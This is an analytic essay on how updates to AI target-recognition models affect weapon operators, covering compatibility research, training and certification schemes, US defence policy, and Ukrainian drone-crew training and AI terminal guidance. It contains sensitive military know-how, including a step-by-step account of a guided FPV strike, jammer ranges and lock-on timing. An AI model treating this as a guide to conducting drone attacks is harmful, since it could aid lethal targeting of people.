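Even the 30 images that both versions get wrong can cause problems if the new version gets them wrong in a different way. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on updating language models, argues that when a new version cannot improve on an answer, it should at least stay consistent with what users expect. A crew may know that when the old version labels something beside a barn a "tank", it is usually a tractor. That knowledge no longer helps if the new version doesn't detect the tractor at all.

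### The first experiments

The idea of compatibility between a model update and its users comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), who tested it in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI judged whether objects were defective. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer from the AI and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead ask for a perfect answer, which earned nothing.

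Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning when Marvin failed, for example on objects that were both blue and square. A player who knew exactly when Marvin failed would have earned 3.2 cents per object on average.

After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better than they would have with the old version. For others, the update also introduced new errors, and they did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate version. Their results settled once they had learned the new pattern of errors.

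Bansal and colleagues assigned the correct answers in their game at random, so players could not tell by looking at an object that Marvin was wrong. A drone crew can check the model's answer by looking at the vehicle, so it might lose less from an update than the players did. But the players found out after every object whether they had chosen well, while a crew may never learn what it hit, so it might take much longer to recover.

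Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every model improved, but compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. Starting from only 200 examples probably exaggerates the problem, since a fielded weapon's model would have been trained on far more.

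### Negative flips in newer models

Later research has found negative flips in much larger models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studied updates that add new classes to an image classifier. In one update on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the error rate on the original classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%. Yet 6.1% of the images were negative flips, so more than a quarter of the new model's errors were on images the old model had classified correctly.

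Adding classes is a particular risk because it leaves less room between them, so a small shift can change an answer that was both right and confident. In another of their tests, the error rate on the original classes rose from 25.6% to 28.4%. Teaching a model to recognise a new enemy vehicle may make it worse at recognising the old ones.

Language models can also fail after an update at tasks they previously solved, which matters for target-nomination software that includes one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models from four families. The study's five main updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. Depending on the update, the old version had solved between 121 and 296 of a set of programming tasks, and the new version failed between 17 and 40 of those.

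Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would identify negative flips, the cases an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong, without a full test. On multiple-choice questions from one large benchmark, the new model's low confidence ranked a flipped question above an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which users in the field would not have, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Other signals worked better for some tasks and some updates, but none worked for all. The flips were also not simply the questions that had been hard for the old model.

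Operators are unlikely to notice a model update on their own. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs using face-recognition software. The researchers switched at random between a 2017 model and a much better one from 2021. Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed since the previous photograph only 49% of the time, although the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20.

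The better model also helped people less than its test results suggested. By itself, it found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old model. People found 63% with the better model and 56% with the old one, and made about as many false identifications with both. The participants were beginners who each saw only eight photographs, so a crew with months of practice might notice more.

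Users may also keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, as they often did in one study cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025). In another study cited there, telling people about an update helped to repair trust after failures. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on an AI's answers and then saw several that were confident but wrong. They became worse at judging when the AI was right and did not begin to recover until about 25 examples later. Even then, they bet less than before. A drone crew could take weeks to see 25 examples, which take minutes in the laboratory.

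### The pace of updates and the training load

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, wants new models to reach its forces much faster. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* of 9 January 2026 orders the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy also calls for "rapid model updates across all echelons", but does not mention retraining the people who use the models.

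The 30-day target concerns commercial models such as those behind chatbots, not the recognition software in a munition. It could still affect people who choose what to attack, because one of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for planning and decision support up to the attack. The 30-day target limits how long each new model takes to arrive, not how many arrive. Of the five main updates that Sheng and Lu studied, each came two to seven months after the version it replaced.

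US forces do not appear to publish how often they replace the recognition model in any fielded weapon. Monthly updates are a reasonable assumption for a model that developers retrain on new images from the front.

If a model changes 12 times a year and each change requires six hours of training, each operator would need 72 hours of training a year, or nine working days. A unit with 200 operators would need 14,400 hours. This is in addition to the practice that operators need to keep up their manual skills.

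Each update requires time to prepare a lesson as well as hours to teach it. If testers need a week to compare the old and new versions, instructors need a week to write the lesson, and the unit needs two weeks to train all 200 people, the last crews finish 28 days after the update arrives, when the next one is nearly due. With another week of delay, some crews would always be studying a version they no longer use.

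Newer Pentagon rules should at least produce better records. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test software. They must also check an AI system's performance before deployment and keep monitoring it in operation. The training Harper describes is for software developers. As he reports it, the instruction, like the directive on autonomous weapons, does not assign anyone to tell operators what has changed.

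### Sorting updates and teaching the differences

Most updates probably do not need six hours of training. A service could run both versions of the model on the same labelled images, list every answer that changed, and base the training on that list, much as aviation regulators set a training level for each difference between aircraft. The hours and frequencies below are invented.

| What the comparison shows | Training | Updates a year | Hours per operator a year |
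|---|---|---|---|
| No new group of errors | Ten-minute notice | 8 | 1.3 |
| New errors in cases that crews already check | One-hour lesson with recorded examples | 3 | 3 |
| New errors in cases that crews trust, or a new function | Six hours, including simulator practice | 1 | 6 |
| Total | | 12 | 10.3 |

The unit's load falls from 14,400 hours to about 2,100. This saving depends on putting each update in the right row, and average compatibility is a poor guide to that. In the first example, compatibility is 97% whether the 30 negative flips are scattered across all kinds of vehicle and weather or are all trucks in snow. Scattered flips give an instructor little to teach. But if all 30 are trucks in snow, and the test contains only 40 such images, the new version gets at least three-quarters of them wrong. Testers should therefore look for the largest group of related flips.

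They also need to know when crews trust the model. Bansal and colleagues distinguish an update that introduces no new errors from one that introduces none in cases where a particular user relies on the model. The second standard is easier to meet and closer to what a crew needs. For example, a new error on vehicles under trees does little damage if every crew already checks such vehicles by eye.

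The lesson should include cases the update has fixed as well as those it has broken, or crews will keep rejecting labels that are now correct. Recorded clips of both are easy to produce because the comparison has already identified the cases. No study appears to have tested such lessons on weapon crews, but the earlier experiments with automated aids suggest that practice on actual failures works better than a warning, so a written notice is weak protection against serious errors.

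The comparison reveals only flips that occur on the test images. A developer who wants to avoid the cost of retraining, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, has a reason to choose images on which the two versions agree, so someone independent of the developer should choose the test images.

### Agreeing limits on change in advance

A service could also limit how much a developer may change the model without new training for crews. US law has allowed something similar for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency can require the plan to include updated instructions for users.

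For a weapon, the agreement might allow a routine update only if it adds no function and, for each vehicle type, misidentifies no more than 2% of the images that the old version identified correctly. Crew certificates would stay valid after an update within these limits, but crews would need a lesson and a check after any other update.

Checking a limit like this requires many test images. Even if testers find no negative flips among 150 images of a vehicle type, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. They would need that many images for every vehicle type and every kind of weather the agreement covers, but armies often have few images of the enemy's newest equipment.

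Developers can train models to stay within such limits. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on examples that the old version got right)

A larger λ makes training penalise new errors more heavily relative to old ones. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but seeking more compatibility made the model worse. Ricci and colleagues used a different method and reduced negative flips on ImageNet from 9.2% to 6.1% of images without raising the overall error rate. That reduction is useful, but about two-thirds of the flips remain.

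In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) tailored model updates to individual users. This improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some people. This approach would suit a personal assistant better than a weapon, because an army that gave each crew its own version would have to test and certify every version.

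The medical comparison is weaker for weapons because an enemy, unlike a disease, can study the system and may introduce a decoy that the agreed plan did not foresee. The update needed to counter that decoy may exceed the plan's limits.

### Holding the update or keeping the old version

In theory, the safest course is to hold an update until crews have learned it. In the first example, errors that get past the crew stay at 20 per 1,000 during the wait, instead of rising to 36, and fall to 12 once trained crews have the update. A service could release the update to each crew as soon as that crew finishes the lesson.

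A staggered release leaves two versions in use at once, so a commander who moves a crew or combines two units has to know which version each one has. Similar confusion, over modes rather than versions, contributed to the Patriot shootdown of a US Navy jet in 2003. Displays and the crew list that commanders use to assign missions should both show the version.

Crews could also be allowed to choose between versions. Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs after it added a new face-recognition model and kept the old one. Across 100 photographs, users preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Each model sometimes found a person the other had missed. But the users contradicted one another when explaining how the models differed, so they may have chosen more from habit than from knowledge.

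Software could make the choice by sending risky cases back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of cases that looked most likely to be negative flips. Only one of the three results they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The first example helps explain why. On 100 of the 1,000 images, only one version is right, and it is the new one on 70 of them and the old one on 30. Going back to the old answer on all 100 would repair 30 errors and create 70.

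It may be better to run both versions and mark the images on which their labels differ. In the example, a crew would have to check at least 100 marked images, which would include all 30 negative flips. A staff with several minutes per target could do this, but an air-defence crew could not. A small munition may also lack the computing power to run two models.

The old version of the model is most valuable as a fallback if the new one fails badly, so a service needs to keep it installed and supported for a few weeks, and crews need to remember how it behaves.

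### Short checks on new failures

A certificate could specify the model version it covers and lapse when a significant update arrives. The operator would renew it by passing a short test using recordings. People judged 50 AI answers in Li and Steyvers's nine-minute exercise, so a test with 50 short clips might take ten to fifteen minutes. Twelve such tests a year would take each operator three hours at most.

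A reasonable test might mix ten new failures with ten cases that the update has fixed and 30 on which nothing has changed.

Ten clips of new failures are enough to distinguish operators who have learned to catch them from those who have not. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, an operator who catches 90% of such errors will pass about 93% of the time, while one who catches half will pass about 5% of the time. Distinguishing an operator who catches 80% from one who catches 90% would take far more clips, so a ten-clip test cannot rank good operators.

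The result of a quick check also has to affect what the operator does next. An operator who fails could repeat the lesson the same day, stay on the old version or work beside someone who has passed. If commanders routinely waive the result because they are short of people, the certificate will be little evidence of what crews can do.

Because the check tests recognition in a quiet room straight after a lesson, it does not show whether the crew will speak up in time or remember the new failure three months later. A service would still need to run full crew exercises that include the current version's errors, though at longer intervals.

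### Certifying a person and a system together

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that operators should get to know a model much earlier, by being present while developers train it. He compares people who work with opaque military AI to the handlers of combat dogs, who need not know how a dog's brain works but have watched it learn and know what is likely to upset it. He thinks operators should see the model's mistakes during training and try to trick it. They should also take part in repairs after a mission and have a say in decisions about retraining.

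Wood proposes pairing and familiarity but not a formal certificate. A service could add one by qualifying a named person with a named model version, much as armed forces commonly certify a dog and its handler as a team. It would then be clear that an operator who is excellent with one version has not yet shown skill with the next.

The comparison with a dog and its handler is least helpful for model updates. A dog changes slowly and in its handler's presence, whereas an update can alter a model's behaviour overnight without changing the name on the screen. This is closer to replacing the dog. If every update cancelled the certificate, the unit would again have to provide 72 hours of training a year for each operator.

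The number of operators is another obstacle. A dog has one or two handlers, but thousands of drones may run the same model, and their pilots cannot all sit in on its training. Wood recognises that networked systems can spread one failure across many weapons, and concludes that these systems need even closer ties to their handlers. It would be more practical for each unit to send a few experienced operators to help train and test every new model, then have them teach the others. British policy already requires users to take part in testing updates, so it would only need to add the teaching.

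Wood also expects familiarity to give handlers reliable "gut feelings" about when a system is about to fail, but the evidence for this is weak. The people in the photograph experiment could not sense that the model had changed, and even the website's regular users developed conflicting theories about it. Handlers would have much deeper experience, but nobody appears to have measured whether it makes their instincts more accurate. A service should test those instincts with recordings before relying on them.

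The proposal is strongest on responsibility. Under Wood's approach, the handler is responsible for what the system does and must stop an attack that seems too dangerous. It would be unfair to hold handlers responsible for a version that arrived the night before without explanation, so they also need the right to refuse a new version until someone has explained it.

### The military case against delay

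All these schemes except advance limits take time, which an enemy can use. Armies change their camouflage, decoys and jamming when they see what works against them, and Ukrainian units have had to update drones at the front for this reason. A model that was accurate in spring may by autumn miss real missiles or mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, and those errors also kill people.

In its strategy memo, the Department of War tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and counts testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. It also creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. The duty to certify operators comes from a departmental directive, so the board could perhaps waive it, although the memo does not mention it.

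In the first example, suppose the enemy introduces a new kind of netting that raises the old version's errors from 100 to 300 per 1,000 images. The crew still catches 80% of the familiar errors but none of the 200 new ones, so it misses 220. If the new version can detect targets through the netting and otherwise performs as before, an untrained crew misses only 36 errors, so delaying the update for a week of lessons would be a serious mistake. Immediate release would be the better choice even if the netting caused only 17 unfamiliar errors per 1,000 images.

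But when the enemy has changed nothing, the same immediate release raises the number of errors the crew misses from 20 to 36. No general rule in favour of either speed or waiting is right in both situations. Commanders need to know how well the old version is performing now, not how it performed in its original trials. They could learn this from the monitoring that the September instruction requires, if it includes recent field cases whose true identity someone has established.

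Testers can give crews some protection even when an update is urgent. Within hours, they can compare the old and new versions on stored images and send out a warning about the largest group of new errors. If that group is trucks in snow, the commander can release the new version the same day but forbid attacks on trucks in snow based on the model's label alone until each crew has passed the check.

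## Training drone operators in wartime Ukraine

Ukraine trains drone crews during a war in which both sides keep changing their equipment. According to *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a London School of Economics study, a drone built today will be vulnerable to new jamming and other countermeasures within six months. Ukrainian crews therefore get a few weeks of instruction, some of it from the drones' makers, and continue learning at the front.

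### From recruit to crew member

People become drone pilots in Ukraine by several routes. Many take a civilian course before they join the army. The defence ministry and the Dignitas Foundation launched a free month-long course for adults who have not yet signed a contract, according to Online.UA's *Ukrainian MOD launches project for recruiting and drone operators training*. Other pilots come from the infantry. Some Western volunteers who went to Ukraine to fight on the ground are now learning to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, according to Katola's (2026) *Foreign volunteers retrain as drone operators as Ukraine's battlefield changes*.

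The table follows a recruit who joins the 1st Azov Corps of the National Guard. It draws on Matlack and Gill's interviews with Ukrainian trainers and manufacturers in the third quarter of 2025, so some details may have changed.

| Stage | Length | Who teaches | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic military training | 51 days | The army | Soldiering, surviving drone attacks, first contact with drones |
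| First drone course | Five weeks | Army instructors, with visiting instructors from makers and charities | Quadcopters and reconnaissance |
| Specialist course | Three to four weeks | The corps | FPV attack, reconnaissance or long-range strike |
| Shadowing | Not fixed | A frontline drone team | Real missions |

This recruit trains for 15 or 16 weeks before shadowing a team, and spends just over half of that time on drones. The General Staff sets about 70% of the curriculum for the first drone course, and instructors choose the rest. Azov's commanders revise the specialist courses every cycle. The person in charge of shadowing told Matlack and Gill that it was the most critical stage.

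Instructors told RBC-Ukraine for *Від симулятора до фронту* (2026) that people can learn basic control of a drone in a few days, but courses usually last two to six weeks. Trainees spend the rest of the time learning related skills, such as assessing weather, terrain and jamming, and directing artillery. Training centres can extend a course if bad weather stops flights.

Simulators are the newest part of these courses, which also include theory and live practice. UFDS, a free Ukrainian simulator, added two interceptor drones in August 2026 so that crews could learn to use them before receiving them (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever*). The air force's Vartovii simulator uses copies of Russia's Geran attack drones as targets and has separate stations for the interceptor's pilot and a gunner (Janes, June 2026), so two people can practise as a crew. Matlack and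 Gill mention no standard number of simulator or flying hours.

Mykola Smetaniuk, a training adviser at the Come Back Alive foundation, said in the RBC-Ukraine article that commanders want trained people but are reluctant to release anyone for six weeks. He also said that distrust of training centres persists within the army. More instructors now spend time serving with combat units and bring what they learn back to the course. At the army centre that Matlack and Gill describe, instructors must also practise with experienced operators for two or three days a month.

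### Numbers trained and state certificates

Published totals for people trained differ widely because they count different things. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Scaling up the aviation personnel training system in 2025* reports more than 5,000 drone operators trained that year. Three large charities told Matlack and Gill that they had trained over 250,000 people since 2022, but that total includes courses in engineering, navigation and defence against drones. Manufacturers also report their own graduates. Vyriy Industries and its partner centres have taught more than 500 soldiers to fly its Sokil reconnaissance drone, according to Militarnyi's *More Than 500 Soldiers Trained to Operate Sokil UAVs* (2026). None of these figures comes with a pass rate, so they show how many people were trained but little about how well.

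The government began certifying schools in October 2024 under Resolution 1129. By the end of 2025, it had authorised 34 institutions, 19 of which focused on aerial drones. A school needs at least three drones, a training programme and more than three certified instructors, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Government starts certification of private schools for drone operators* (2024). Its graduates take exams and can then obtain military specialty 216, for uncrewed aircraft crews. In December 2025, the ministry also allowed drone schools to train and certify operators of ground robots, according to ArmyInform's *UAV pilot schools granted the right to train ground robotic systems specialists* (2025).

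These entry requirements concern a school's resources. Ukrainska Pravda's list of them does not include teaching how a model fails. The scheme began as a two-year experiment, according to UNN's *Cabinet of Ministers launches pilot project to certify UAV operator schools*, so it would have ended in October 2026 unless the government extended it.

Charities with a separate "critical status" can keep their instructors out of the draft if they train a set number of service members. This protects scarce instructors, but it also gives the charities a reason to pass weak students. Matlack and Gill report that the framework requires graduates to meet the military's baseline, which makes the quality of the exams important.

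### How a guided strike works

Most of the AI in Ukrainian attack drones helps with particular tasks, such as following a target or flying the last part of the route. The fullest public description of how pilots use it is CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar. One widely used guidance system, VGI-9, works like this:

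1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN. Without it, an enemy who captures the drone cannot use the targeting function.
2. The pilot flies to the target area by hand, watching live video with an enlarged section in one corner. Figures on the screen show how badly jamming is affecting the signal.
3. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
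4. The pilot finds the target, confirms it by eye and turns on the lock.
5. The software follows the selected point and flies the final descent. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the path slightly, for example towards thinner armour.

To use TFL-1, a rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the operator only has to flip a switch. A red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline.

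TFL-1 guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to a Le Monde report summarised by RBC-Ukraine. The portable jammers that protect valuable Russian equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot can lock on before the drone enters the jammed area. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, the drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds. If the link fails just after the lock, nobody can call off the attack in that time, so crews have to treat the lock as the decision to attack.

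Under the US definition, these are semi-autonomous weapons, because a person selects the target. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS published its study.

Some newer products also find the target. The maker of a module called ZIR told CSIS that it detects vehicles and people automatically and locks on from a kilometre away. Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) quotes someone praising AI that marks a target at that distance when "you may not even see the target". This helps crews find camouflaged vehicles, but a pilot who cannot see an object cannot check whether the software has identified it correctly. Flying closer gives a better view but brings the drone nearer to jammers, so crews need a rule for when to accept a distant lock and when to wait.

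### Which skills remain

| Skill | Effect of terminal guidance |
|---|---|
| Steering the last few hundred metres | Less necessary while the software works |
| Hitting a moving vehicle by hand | Less necessary |
| Reaching the target area | Still necessary on most FPV drones |
| Identifying the target | Still necessary, and often from further away |
| Reading the signs of jamming | Still necessary, to choose when to lock on |
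| Judging whether the lock is on the right object | New |
| Attacking by hand after a software failure | Still necessary, with less practice |

The software helps most in the second row, because it runs on the drone and does not have to wait for the video link. CSIS reports that video can reach the pilot two to three seconds late, and in that time a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

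The pilot may lock onto the wrong vehicle, and the software will then follow it. The software may also switch from the right vehicle to something else when the vehicle passes behind trees or beside another truck. Trainees can practise avoiding the first error with identification exercises. To catch the second, they need to keep watching the square after it appears, which is harder to remember once the software is flying the drone.

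Manual flying is the skill operators are most at risk of losing. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that small FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. A pilot who has always attacked with guidance would probably start near the low end of these rates when the guidance fails, and earlier research on lost manual skills gives little reason to expect occasional refreshers to be enough. CSIS found that drone schools teach both manual and assisted flight, which is a sensible precaution.

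### Hit rates and training times

Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but that holds only if the earlier rate was about 20%. From 10%, the improvement would be at least sevenfold.

The figures are consistent with another CSIS finding, that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. At a 12% success rate, a unit needs about eight drones on average for one hit, and at 75% it needs between one and two.

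The estimates come from interviews, some with companies that sell the technology, and not from a controlled comparison. Units with the new modules may also have better pilots or choose easier targets. A strike within a "reasonable" radius counts as a hit, so a hit may damage a tank without destroying it.

Manufacturers make stronger claims on less evidence. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that TFL-1 hit its target in all ten early trials. A system with a true hit rate of 74% would still do that about one time in 20.

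The government has begun running its own trials. In September 2026, the defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence-innovation programme, tested seven drone guidance systems. According to InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured target from at least 500 metres and hit it without a pilot steering. A system that hit the target in two of three attempts was recommended for purchase, and six of the seven makers passed.

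A common test is a big improvement on makers' demonstrations, but three attempts can't measure reliability. A drone that hits only half the time would pass half of such tests. The criteria that InternetUA lists include no decoys or civilian vehicles. They also cover only the product, and an ordinary crew could do worse with the same drone.

The claimed training times for autonomous functions are also short. A Ukrainian instructor told CSIS that operators can learn these functions in hours or even minutes, and the CSIS study gives a range of 30 minutes to one day. UAS Vision repeats a claim that new operators can learn TFL-1 in about ten seconds. That may be enough time to learn the switch, but it is not enough to learn to recognize when the targeting square is on the wrong vehicle, and none of these figures comes with a test of that skill.

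These claims seem to conflict with an estimate that Matlack and Gill often heard, that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot. Both could be partly right, because guidance takes over the final approach but the pilot still has to reach the area, find a target and choose the moment. But neither measures how much skill matters with guided drones. A useful trial would give novices and experienced pilots the same guided drones and compare how often each group locks onto the wrong target as well as how often it hits the right one.

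### How widespread the technology is

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, out of nearly two million drones it was contracting for. The numbers have since grown quickly. Ukrainian factories make tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules each month, according to DroneXL (2026). A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance.

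Successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, according to the Ukrainian ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. This shows wider use but not necessarily better accuracy, because the ministry gives neither the starting number nor the number of launches.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of the manufacturer The Fourth Law, predicted in 2025 that most frontline drones would have similar guidance within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The technology has spread more slowly than that. For-UA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ministry still described machine vision on every frontline drone as a strategic goal. Schools will have to train crews for both guided and unguided drones for some time.

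### How changes reach crews

Ukraine's drone makers deal directly with their users. Matlack and Gill report that the best companies run a 24-hour phone line and sometimes give advice during combat. Staff sort each problem and pass it to the design, production or training team. Makers' instructors teach at army centres and occasionally go to the front with units to test equipment. One foreign manufacturer sends all its employees in Ukraine, whatever their job, through the same five-week course as recruits.

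Combat units also help shape the software. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies that train small models on small sets of images so they can retrain the models quickly when the enemy changes its decoys or camouflage. The images come from the companies' battlefield work, social media and military collections that companies can use in a protected environment. Brave1 has opened a similar collection for air defence.

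How quickly a crew's problem can be addressed depends on what has to change. Crews can get advice from a hotline immediately. Fitting the ZIR module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, while The Fourth Law and TAF Industries needed a few months to turn a joint project into a drone that units could order. Retraining a small model can be much quicker than either, but it is less clear how long it takes to get from a crew's complaint to a tested new version.

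Direct contact has an advantage over the US system of directives and reviews, since the person who sees a new decoy can speak to the person who can retrain the model. But it works best for errors that crews notice, such as a lock that drops or a module that will not start. If a drone hits a tractor after the video link fails, the pilot may never learn of it, and the error will then be missing from the maker's records and next training set.

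Information also seems to flow better from crews to makers than from makers to crews. Matlack and Gill describe in detail how complaints reach makers, but say much less about how makers warn crews that a new version behaves differently. A company that already answers calls from the front could easily send each unit a few clips of new errors with every update.

### What stands in for certification

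Ukraine has many checks, but each covers a different part of the problem. The last column below is an inference from the published descriptions.

| What needs checking | Main check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | An exam at a certified school | Skill with the particular drone and software version |
| Skill on one drone | The maker's course | Faults that the maker prefers not to stress |
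| The crew | Shadowing at the front and the unit's own judgement | Differences in standard between units |
| The drone | State approval and trials such as Brave1's | Mistakes by ordinary crews |
| A new software version | Contact with the maker | Whether the crew has learned the new errors |

State approval appears to be demanding for the drones themselves. Razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* reports Azhnyuk as saying that approval took "significantly longer" for an autonomous drone than for an ordinary one because the system was much stricter. He was speaking as a maker about his own product, but the US directive also covers weapons in more detail than their operators.

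The best argument for the Ukrainian approach is that combat constantly tests crews. A unit will soon notice a pilot who misses every target and can send that pilot back for more training. Combat is a poor test for rarer mistakes, though. A crew could hit 75 targets in 100 flights and look excellent even if three of those hits were on the wrong vehicles. To find such mistakes, units would need to review recordings of successful strikes as well as failed ones.

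### Evidence of errors

The published hit rates do not show how often guided drones strike the wrong object. CSIS documents conditions that make errors likely: decoys and camouflage that confuse both people and algorithms, fog, snow, darkness, and dense towns where even well-trained operators often get confused. It also quotes Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who then commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, as saying that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones, but this is not evidence that drones attack their own side.

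Errors by fully autonomous drones are hard to count, as a trial near Bakhmut shows. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that about two years earlier, drones in the trial lost contact with their operators on entering an area and then chose targets themselves, according to InternetUA's summary (June 2026). Developers said that destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were later found there. These losses show that the drones could attack, but not what else they evaluated as targets or whether they made mistakes. Ukraine has not adopted the method widely.

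The ministry says that a person decides whether to use force, and Robert Brovdi, who now commands the drone forces, has warned of the danger of losing control over military AI, as 24 Kanal (2026) reported. Instructors cannot learn from either statement what mistakes crews make. To identify those mistakes, Ukraine would have to record what each guided drone was locked on to and compare it with what the drone hit.

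### Russia and NATO

Russia is the only other country that trains drone operators on this scale, according to Matlack and Gill. They cite an American military study describing thousands of Russian training facilities and a target of 1.5 million operators by 2030. Russian crews also use terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reported that in May 2025 developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik attack drone and said that it strikes by itself once an operator has chosen the target. Tyuvik pilots presumably face the same problem of judging a target lock before the link fails.

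NATO countries have started to learn from Ukrainian instructors. *Built by Ukrainian officers from real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a drone-warfare course that Ukrainian officers built from combat experience gained "NATO Selected" status in September 2026 and has trained officers from more than ten countries. Denmark is investing €33 million in training facilities in Ukraine. By March 2026, Ukraine had announced that it would stop sending recruits abroad for training, partly because its partners lacked experience of modern war.

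Matlack and Gill want European armies to copy the close links between Ukrainian soldiers, charities and drone manufacturers, and to let small units buy drones for experiments. Both changes would help crews adapt to new equipment. The hardest part of Ukraine's training to copy is the period of shadowing at the front, which an army at peace cannot offer. Ukrainian instructors and recordings of real strikes could partly replace it, provided the recordings include locks on the wrong target and abandoned attacks as well as hits.
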